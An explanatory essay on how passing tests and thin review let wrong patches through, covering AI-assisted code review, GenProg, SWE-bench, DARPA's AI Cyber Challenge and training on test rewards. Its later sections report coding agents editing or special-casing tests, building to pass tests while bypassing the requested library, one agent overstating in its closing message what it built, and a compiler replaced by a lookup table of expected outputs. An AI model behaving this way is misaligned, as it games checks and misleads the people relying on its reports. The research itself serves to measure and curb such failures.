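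They reached the target in ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because the company had turned a count into a target, He and colleagues checked whether developers were inflating it, and found little sign that they were. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made pull requests smaller. AI may not account for all of the increase. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a more cautious estimate of about 1.5 times the earlier output, and developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily.

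Review changed much more than the output figures alone would suggest.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 number, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. This growth in volume, combined with the first row of the table, means that about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

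An approval without comment is not necessarily careless, because some patches are simple and correct. Reviewers also did not approve machine-written code without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first review to merge, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The decline in attention affected the whole queue, including patches people wrote themselves.

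*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. About 80% of these still had a human reviewer, the same share as before, so counting reviews would have missed most of the change. AI-assisted pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have one. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects.

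Reviewers may also give the least scrutiny to the changes that need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares open-source contributors by how much of the existing code they own, a rough guide to how well they know it. Among pull requests that people wrote with AI, those from contributors with little ownership won approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote without AI. Newcomers may simply use AI for small, safe tasks, and the study does not establish what kinds of task each group took on. If the tasks are comparable, projects are reviewing AI-assisted changes least closely when they come from the contributors least likely to know the design assumptions.

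### What the revert rate can miss

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning patches that cancel an earlier patch, fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting through many more bad patches. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written patch, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that.

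Programmers revert a patch only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to the patch and decides that undoing the patch is the best fix. Judged by revert rate, Debian's change would have counted as a success for almost 20 months. In the shop with the broken lamp, the missing log entry causes trouble only after a crash, and by then other features may depend on the write-off button. The programmers would probably repair the button with another patch instead of removing it, so the revert rate would never include the original mistake.

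Rapid growth in the number of patches also makes the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose that 2% of patches eventually need reverting, that each fault takes a year to surface, and that the number of patches triples during that year. The reverts then equal only about 0.7% of the current number of patches, although the quality of the work hasn't changed. He and colleagues mention this dilution as one reason for caution. They also note that reverts and quick fixes miss undiscovered defects and any loss of maintainability. One would expect a patch that works but breaks a design assumption to make the system harder to maintain.

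### Tests as evidence for a reviewer

A reviewer with little time has to rely on other evidence, and the easiest to get is a list of passing tests. Reviewers can reasonably be less suspicious of a patch that passes. In the earlier example, four-fifths of the 100 attempted patches were wrong, compared with one-third of those that passed.

Tests filter out most of the patches that give wrong answers in ordinary use, which are the ones a reviewer would have caught most easily by checking whether the code works. Any remaining mistakes are in behavior the tests don't check. A reviewer who skims because the tests passed, or who tries the same ordinary cases again, is unlikely to find them.

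It is less clear how much tests influence maintainers. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make open-source software faster or less wasteful. Among those already decided, maintainers accepted 55% of the ones that changed a test and 58% of the ones that didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison covers only tests that came with a patch, so it doesn't show how maintainers respond when a project's existing tests pass. Acceptance varied far more with the project's history. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of their other agent-written pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Maintainers may have good reasons to trust an agent that has done well before, but they can't tell much from its earlier patches about which assumptions the next one touches.

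To check how useful the supplied tests were, Qi and colleagues ran the code from before and after 30 merged fixes that included test changes. The pull request's own tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of these they passed even without the fix, so a reviewer could not tell from those passing tests whether the fix achieved its purpose.

The figure needs careful reading because these were all performance fixes, which are supposed to make code faster without changing its answers. A good test of those answers should pass both before and after the fix. Such a test can catch breakage, and it is misleading only when a reviewer takes it as evidence that the code got faster. Of the 30 fixes, only two came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow. In Rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, Copilot added a test that required a function to handle 100 file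 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

The tests also had gaps. Qi and colleagues generated further tests for the changed code and found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes had altered the program's behaviour in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed where the old code had not, or gave a different result, on inputs that the function was meant to handle. They had chosen fixes that were practical to run, so the proportion may not hold for agent-written patches in general. A later experiment with maintainers gives a broader view of what projects accept.

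One of the ten fixes changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the fix, a blocked client could get through again once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another fix changed a permission system in which each role inherits its parent's permissions. If a conditional permission in the child role failed, the new code ignored the permission the parent had granted. The pull requests' own tests covered neither case, and a reviewer would have needed to know how the limiter behaves under load, or how roles inherit permissions, to think of asking about them.

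## Automatically generated patches that pass the tests and are wrong

An automated program repair tool takes a program with a known bug and a test suite, and searches for a patch. For the early tools, the tests were the only description of correct behaviour, so researchers were finding patches that passed the tests but were wrong years before language models could write them.

### GenProg's search

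GenProg was a prominent early tool for repairing programs in the language C. It needs at least one failing test that exposes the bug, and a set of passing tests that describe what the program should keep doing. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), describe its search, which works like this:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that only failing tests execute get a weight of 1, other executed statements get 0.1, and statements that no test executes get 0.
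2. It creates a population of patches, each with one random edit at a place chosen according to these weights. The edit deletes a statement, inserts another before it or replaces it, with equal probability. Any inserted code is a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program.
3. It applies each patch to the original program and runs the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones. The patch's score is the number of tests it passes, with the originally failing tests counting double.
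4. It picks high-scoring patches as parents and combines them in pairs, by joining their lists of edits and dropping each edit with a probability of one half. Every parent and every new patch then gets one more random edit.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes the whole test suite or time runs out.

Researchers call this approach generate-and-validate. The retry calculation from earlier applies here, with patches generated mechanically and without any theory of the program. Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported that it repaired 55, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time.

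### What the repairs did

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which normally indicates success, and had ignored what it printed. The other 18 defects had a plausible patch, and GenProg had correctly fixed two of them.

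Two related tools did little better. RSRepair replaces GenProg's genetic search with random search, and AE is a later system that its developers tested on the same 105 defects.

| Tool | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 |

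Kali, in the last row, can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return` so that a function stops early. Qi, Long and colleagues built it after noticing that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, however complicated they looked, had the same effect as a single deletion. Kali found plausible and correct patches for at least as many defects as any of the other three tools.

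The shop's stock function shows how a deletion can pass. Suppose the function crashes whenever the reason for a stock change is longer than 20 characters, because the log can't store it:

```
def change_stock(product, quantity, reason):
    log.write(product, quantity, reason)
    count[product] = count[product] + quantity
```

A programmer writes a failing test that removes one lamp with a long reason and expects the count to fall from ten to nine. Deleting the `log.write` line makes this test pass, and every older test that checks only the count also passes. But the shop no longer has the stock log that its accounts and recovery code need. Real deletions had similar effects. Some of the plausible patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security holes by removing checks.

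Qi, Long and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those defects. This time it found no patch that passed. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build the right patch from its three kinds of edit. Another repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only three of those. In the earlier notation, *c* was close to zero for most defects, so almost any patch that passed was bound to be wrong. The comparison also makes GenProg look a little worse than it should, because 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did.

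The same test suites had served the projects' programmers reasonably well. Qi, Long and colleagues conclude that tests suitable for human developers may not suit a tool with less context. A programmer who knows why the log exists would never consider deleting it, but a third of the edits GenProg tries are deletions.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), borrowed *overfitting* from statistics to describe patches that pass the tests used to find them but lack the behaviour those tests are meant to check. Their programs were students' answers to introductory C assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one that a tool generated to exercise every branch of a known good answer. They measured overfitting by using one suite to guide the repair and withholding the other to check the result.

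When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Smith and colleagues also found that novice programmers overfitted to the tests, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. Beginners' exercises are far smaller than the programs GenProg worked on, so this comparison does not apply to professional maintenance. It does show that people can also write wrong patches that pass the tests when the tests are most of what they understand about the task.

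### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Language models let repair tools work from a bug report and the surrounding code, and write statements that appear nowhere else in the program. The most popular benchmark for this work is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the tool a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the developers addressed it. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) points out that older benchmarks supplied tests that expose the bug, while SWE-bench does not.

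SWE-bench grades a patch by running the test files that the developers added or changed in their own pull request. At least one test must go from failing to passing, which shows that the patch had some effect on the reported problem. Tests that passed before must still pass. The tool that generates the patch has no access to these tests, so it cannot use them to search for a passing patch, as GenProg did with its tests.

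In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches generated by the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI screened with the help of 93 developers to exclude tasks with unfair tests.

The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers' pull request had changed. When Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. One of these patches, for the web framework Django, had to encode session data in an older format, but its encoding didn't match the function meant to decode it. The tests for that function were in a file the pull request hadn't changed, so the benchmark didn't run them.

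Wang and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' own patch to look for mistakes that no existing test covered. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It prompts a language model with both patches to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other, then runs each test 20 times per patch to discard unreliable ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

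One such patch, by CodeStory, was for SymPy, an algebra library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it also rejected ordinary points, because an unevaluated imaginary part counted as "true" even when it was zero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted imaginary ones. The developers' fix kept the check but rejected a point only if an imaginary part was definitely not zero. Kali could have produced much the same result as CodeStory by forcing the condition to be false.

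A patch that differs from the developers' patch can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 passed the full set of developers' tests. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these patches had raised the tools' reported success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (the abstract gives 6.2).

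If the 51 undecided patches were all wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. In one case, saving a figure from a plotting library had caused an error. The tool's patch left a reloaded figure without its drawing canvas, while the developers' patch kept the canvas available. The bug report didn't cover what should happen after reloading. Someone on the project may have known that other code needed the canvas, but Wang and colleagues could not find it written down. These were early tools by current standards, but a better model would have the same difficulty with an unwritten requirement.

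### Security patches that stop the crash

Repair tools have an unusually clear target when fixing security flaws, because there is often an input that crashes the program and a good patch must prevent that crash. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that found and fixed such flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final, held in August 2025, which contained 63 known flaws in open-source software. The organisers had written most of these flaws for the competition so that language models could not have seen the answers.

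Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the competition and also tried two general-purpose setups on the same 63 flaws. One was the coding agent Claude Code, with a model from early 2025. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both received the crashing input and the crash report. A patch passed automatic validation if the program built, the input no longer crashed it and the project's functional tests succeeded. Two experts then checked the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

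Many of these patches treated the symptom. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, agents often capped the number of iterations and left the cause alone. Other patches stopped the crash by changing something users rely on. A library for unpacking archives needed to check that links inside an archive didn't point to forbidden places. One patch rewrote the relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked them.

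Fixing a flaw in Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, required knowledge of a design decision. Wireshark has two functions that return the length of a packet. `tvb_reported_length` returns the length given by the packet's own fields, and `tvb_captured_length` returns the number of bytes that Wireshark read into memory. The two normally agree if the packet is complete and correctly labelled. But an attacker can send 60 bytes labelled as 4,000, and code that relies on the label will then go past the end of the memory it should be using.

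Wireshark's design assumes that code checks a reported length before using it to control a memory operation. The organisers' notes on AI Cyber Challenge's *cold double* flaw mention "dire warnings" about this throughout Wireshark's documentation, and add that the code looks safe to anyone who hasn't read them. Some of the agents' patches confused the two lengths. Such a patch can still reject the one packet used in the test, and ordinary packets won't reveal the mistake because both functions return the same number for them.

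### What the more accurate systems did

The two highest-scoring systems in the competition did better. Of the patches that counted in the scoring, 16% of Team Atlanta's 37 were wrong, and 21% of the 24 from the security company Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues describe three precautions that were common among the more accurate systems:

- They tested a patch on several inputs that triggered the same flaw, so a patch that blocked only one route to the crash was more likely to fail.
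- Some ran the patched program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing, to look for remaining crashes.
- Some asked a language model whether the patch dealt with the cause of the flaw or only hid it.

The review doesn't establish how much each precaution helped. The competing systems attempted different sets of flaws and chose which patches to submit, so their error rates can't be compared directly with those of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. The team Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right, but it filtered them strictly and submitted few. Theori's system also tested its patches on every crashing input it had, yet only 32% of the patches were correct, mainly because it submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Several reviewers had also competed, some on the winning team.

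Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best combinations fixed about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for the earlier Claude Code. But depending on the combination, between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed automatic validation were still wrong, and many agents still trusted the length stated in the packet.

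The team sorted 145 wrong patches by cause, sometimes listing one patch under several causes. The most common, with 55 entries, was changing or breaking normal behaviour. Another 38 entries were for patches that treated the symptom, and 28 were for checks that were too weak. Testing with more crashing inputs can expose many patches of the last two kinds, but it is much less useful for the first kind because a program can behave wrongly without crashing.

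*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs to measure how much each kind of check catches. The top three agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the only test was the original crashing input, and 75% to 82% when further crashing inputs were added. When the patched program also had to match a carefully checked reference version on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests, they solved only about half of the tasks.

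Shen and colleagues deliberately made this benchmark hard by choosing flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, which are the ones agents tend to edit. Shen and colleagues also count a different result on a harmless input as a failure, but Wang and colleagues found most such differences impossible to judge from the available information. The share of clearly wrong patches could therefore be lower than one half, and it would certainly be lower on an ordinary mix of bugs.

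One of their examples comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program, and its virtual machine runs the translation. The two share a convention that when a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler packs them into a single array. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it didn't pack the arguments when there were 15. The virtual machine then read an ordinary value as an array and crashed.

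The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array before reading it. This stops the reported crash, but the compiler still breaks the convention, and similar calls elsewhere can still crash. If the first of the 15 arguments is an array, the check succeeds, the virtual machine treats that array as the complete list of arguments, and the program calculates a wrong answer without reporting an error, which is arguably worse than before.

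Another way to reduce such mistakes is to choose between passing patches using something other than the tests. Team Atlanta gave a language model several passing patches for the same flaw and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. Its choices usually matched or beat the best single agent's results, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. Unlike further retries, a selector that can tell correct patches from wrong ones better than chance can raise the share of correct patches above the precision ceiling, as long as at least one candidate is correct.

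### Right behaviour, wrong structure

All of these error rates measure behaviour: reviewers or generated tests found that the patched program did something it shouldn't, or failed to do something it should. Several of the patches behaved wrongly because they broke a design assumption, such as mruby's convention about arguments. A patch can also break an assumption without causing wrong behaviour, and these studies would then usually count it as correct. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored patches whose only fault was to fail a project's tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line. That was sensible for a study of behaviour, but their 11% therefore leaves out structural faults, which maintainers also consider when they decide what to merge.

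Suppose a tool writes the shop's button for damaged goods. The button adds a correct entry to the stock log, with "damaged" as the reason, and then lowers the count itself instead of calling the stock function. After every press, the log and the count are exactly what the stock function would have produced, so neither PatchDiff nor any amount of fuzzing would find a difference. But the button breaks the programmers' rule that only the stock function may change the counts.

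Six months later, a programmer adds a rule to the stock function that reorders any product when its count falls below five. Every test of the new rule passes. Sales trigger a reorder but write-offs don't, so lamps can run out through breakage without anyone ordering more. The programmer who investigates will probably start with the reorder rule, because it is the newest change and the button has worked correctly since it was merged.

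## What coding agents do when tests define the finished job

GenProg used tests to choose among patches. Developers of language models also use tests to train the model that writes the patches, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of patch that pass. Users then often give the trained agent a test suite and let it run the tests without limit. In both training and use, the job counts as finished when the tests pass.

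### Test results as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how one language model developer builds coding tasks from real pull requests. As in SWE-bench, the agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and its patch must pass the tests from the original pull request. The patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.

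A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, it gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

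Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the shop's refund. Two append a new entry of +10, two change the old entry from −30 to −20, and four fail the test. The average reward is 4/8 = 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. The formula uses nothing about a patch except its reward, so it gives every passing patch the same advantage, whether the patch edits the ledger or appends to it.

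Training of this kind can remove failures without raising the share of passing patches that are correct. In the earlier retry example, correct patches outnumbered wrong ones that passed by two to one. If training eliminated the failures and kept that ratio, a third of the trained model's patches would be wrong, just as with unlimited retries. In practice, wrong patches may become more common relative to correct ones if they are easier to produce reliably, or less common if whatever helps the model pass also helps it respect the design. But the reward alone is no reason to expect a decrease.

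### Wrong patches that earn the reward

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rewarded patches are wrong. The study used SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 training tasks whose tests the agent cannot see. On 512 of these tasks, a small model wrote 1,854 different patches that passed. Two larger models from different companies then labelled each patch and wrote short programs to expose the ones they labelled wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it wrong and one of these programs gave the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch.

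By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong and another 37.3% remained undetermined. Both models judged the remaining 37% or so correct. One wrong patch, for the data-analysis library pandas, ignored the `into` option, which had worked before and which no test in the task covered.

The rule finds only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. It can also count correct patches as wrong. Two of the researchers independently examined 15 of the patches it had counted as wrong, and one agreed about 10 and the other about 12. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be somewhat below 26% or well above it.

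Tests can also reject correct fixes. Zhang and colleagues found at least one such test in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. In another pandas task, the agent had to add a warning when users passed data in an outdated way. The task description didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the pandas developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The only two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. Although the model never saw the test, training still pushed it towards the developers' wording, which only the test required.

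Stating the missing requirement in the description can repair some of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues attempted this for 588 tasks, and 184 of the repairs passed all their checks. In one of these, they added a sentence giving the error message the test expected, and the small model then solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none. Models they trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks.

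These repairs don't address wrong patches that pass. To catch those, Zhang and colleagues turned the programs that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 tasks, but the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample. More than half of the wrong patches in that sample were for tasks without new tests. Uncertainty about what counts as correct was another obstacle. In a task from the data-checking library pydantic, five of seven passing patches were wrong. The researchers discarded four of the five candidate tests because each also rejected a patch whose correctness was in dispute, and the remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches.

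Adding the new tests to the reward hardly changed the model's behaviour. In two training runs, the model passed those tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than it would have if trained without them. Benchmark scores did not change detectably, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they could easily miss an improvement. The experiment used one small model and short training runs, and stronger tests may help more at a larger scale.

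### A table, a library and 222 tests

A patch to an existing project inherits most of its structure from that project. An agent that builds something new has to create the structure itself, but it may be able to pass the tests without doing so. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two finished agents at Microsoft such a job. Both ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

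The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of parts for web pages. Users of the table can sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to work with Angular, another framework. The agents could consult the complete React code, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave. They were told to write a library of components that other programmers could reuse in their own pages, and explicitly told not to produce "monolithic demos".

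The 222 tests operated the table in a real browser and checked what it did. The original React table passed all of them. A library shows nothing on screen until a page uses it, so the agents also had to build a demonstration page for the tests to run on. Testing this page tests the library only if the page calls the library whenever the table has to do something, and none of the 222 tests checked that it did.

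Ma and colleagues ran each agent three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- **No tests.** The agent was to check its own work against the React version and stop when it believed the job was complete and correct.
- **Tests with a caution.** The agent could run the 222 tests whenever it liked. It saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
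- **Tests without the caution.** The agent had the same access, but the instructions left out the caution and some advice on how to work. They told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The researchers then examined four parts of each result: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. A part was *in use* if the demonstration page used the library's code for it. It was *unused* if the library had working code but the page did the same job with its own code. It was *absent* if the library could at most display the part and only the page's code made it work.

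To confirm these verdicts, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library. For example, they replaced the code that sets a column's width with a "no-op", a method of the same name that does nothing, and reran the resizing tests. In a Claude run whose page used the library, the number of passes fell from 29 to 17. A GPT run with the same perfect total score had its own resizing code in the page, and all 29 tests still passed. Across all the runs, they found 12 unused parts, and disabling them never changed a test result. For comparison, they also disabled each of three parts that were in use, which changed test results every time.

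The table gives the results of the three runs in each condition, in order. A "bypassed" part is one that was unused or absent.

| | No tests | Tests with caution | Tests without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: tests passed, of 222 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Claude: parts bypassed, of 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT: tests passed, of 222 | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
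| GPT: parts bypassed, of 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 the demonstration page did some of the library's work. A library could get a perfect score whether it ran everything or only keyboard navigation.

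In one GPT run without the caution, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but in its closing message it listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had made. In another such run, the library could draw a table but could not sort it, select its rows or resize its columns, so a programmer who installed it would have to write those three features again. Library code that the demonstration page doesn't use is harder to notice than missing code, because it exists and looks finished. A programmer who fixes a sorting bug in the library will still find it on the demonstration page, and the tests will still pass if someone breaks the library's sorting.

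### The run that ignored the tests

The score of 161 in the table comes from a GPT run that had access to the tests but never ran them. The agent opened the help text for the test command once, built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about nine minutes. Its library had working code for all four parts, and its score was within the range of the runs without tests. So merely having tests available does not make an agent bypass the library. But this is only one run, and the shortest of the 12, so the agent may have avoided the problem by stopping early.

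When given tests, Claude ran them 35 to 114 times per run, and each run took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without tests. Claude left out other things that the tests didn't check, even when its page used the whole library. All three libraries it built without being given tests included the file needed to publish them as a package, along with 10 or 11 test files that Claude wrote itself. None of its six results built with tests included either. Some of this difference may come from the project setup tools Claude chose, which also varied between conditions.

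Claude bypassed part of the library in two of its six runs with tests, and GPT in five of six. GPT did so even when the instructions included the caution, while Claude did so only without it. Six runs each are too few to establish a difference between the agents. If both were equally prone to the problem, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The caution may have helped Claude, but other instructions changed along with it.

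The agents' use of the library also varied by feature. The page used the library for keyboard navigation in 10 of the 11 runs that produced a page, far more often than for sorting, selecting or resizing. Ma and colleagues suggest that the way each feature's code attaches to a page may explain the difference. In Angular, a programmer can add keyboard navigation by putting a label on a page element, whereas sorting and selecting need the page to call a separate service and track the result. If this explanation is right, agents bypass a library more often when using it takes more work.

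The comparison with the runs without tests has a weakness. None of those runs produced a demonstration page that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each and made it call the library, which meant that no page tested in that condition could bypass it. In one of these runs, the library had no code for arrow-key navigation, and the researchers' page supplied what little there was. The six rows of zeros show that the agents put their work into a library, but not that they would have used it in a page of their own.

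Agents that ran the tests had an extra page to build, and so an extra place to put code. Ma and colleagues correctly reply that a demonstration page is a normal part of developing such a library, and the agents didn't have to write the features twice. But a condition that asked for a page without supplying tests would help separate the effect of the tests from that of the page. The study also covers only one task, with three repetitions for each agent and condition. It shows that agents can produce this failure under realistic instructions, but not how common the failure is in other work.

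### Editing and exploiting the tests

The agents in this experiment passed valid tests by making the table behave correctly. They did not change the tests or exploit loopholes in them. Some agents do, and this is usually called *reward hacking*, though researchers use the term for several different things.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents break their instructions in order to pass tests. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate measured how often it did.

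GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one test expected a wrong result, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tests' inputs as special cases. These models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also overstate how often agents would do these things in ordinary work, where most tests match the task description.

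The effect of the instructions is more likely to last. On short problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a bad test reduced its violation rate from 92% to 1%. On tasks from real projects, stricter instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, but letting the agent hand the task to a person relieved the pressure to submit something that passed and brought the rate down to 9%. The same option reduced violations much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

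Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the agents then did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing special answers for them. Neither precaution addresses what happened to the table library. The agents there could not read the tests' code, and making the tests read-only would have made no difference because the pages really did sort and select rows.

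Newer measurements suggest that agents still often exploit tests when nothing discourages it, but that developers can prevent much of this. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen researchers trained one of their models with only the test result as its reward, and checked its attempts for shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts both passed and used a shortcut. When a monitor penalised shortcuts during training, that figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. But the same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so a passing attempt with a shortcut it missed would be counted as having none. A copied fix may also be correct. The monitor checked how the agent obtained a pass, whereas the audit of the table library examined what the agent had built.

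On much longer tasks, which can take an agent several hours, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of 20 audited tasks, though none of the attempts earned a reward. These attempts are easy to explain, since they used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same task.

### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares deliberate exploits with less obvious failures on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent received a description and visible tests that each checked one feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features, as real users would, and measured the gap between the two pass rates.

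Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. On one database task, an agent passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had written separate code for each operation, such as joining tables, grouping the resulting rows and filtering the groups, and each piece worked on its own. But the pieces had no shared underlying model to keep track of which columns existed, so the grouping code could not find a column that the joining code had just added.

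Deliberate exploits were rare by comparison. In one striking case, an agent asked to write a C compiler built a 2,900-line table that stored the right output for each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program supervising the run discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. Selection by visible tests also produces the wrong patches in the retry calculation, but the difference between the two candidates is much larger here.

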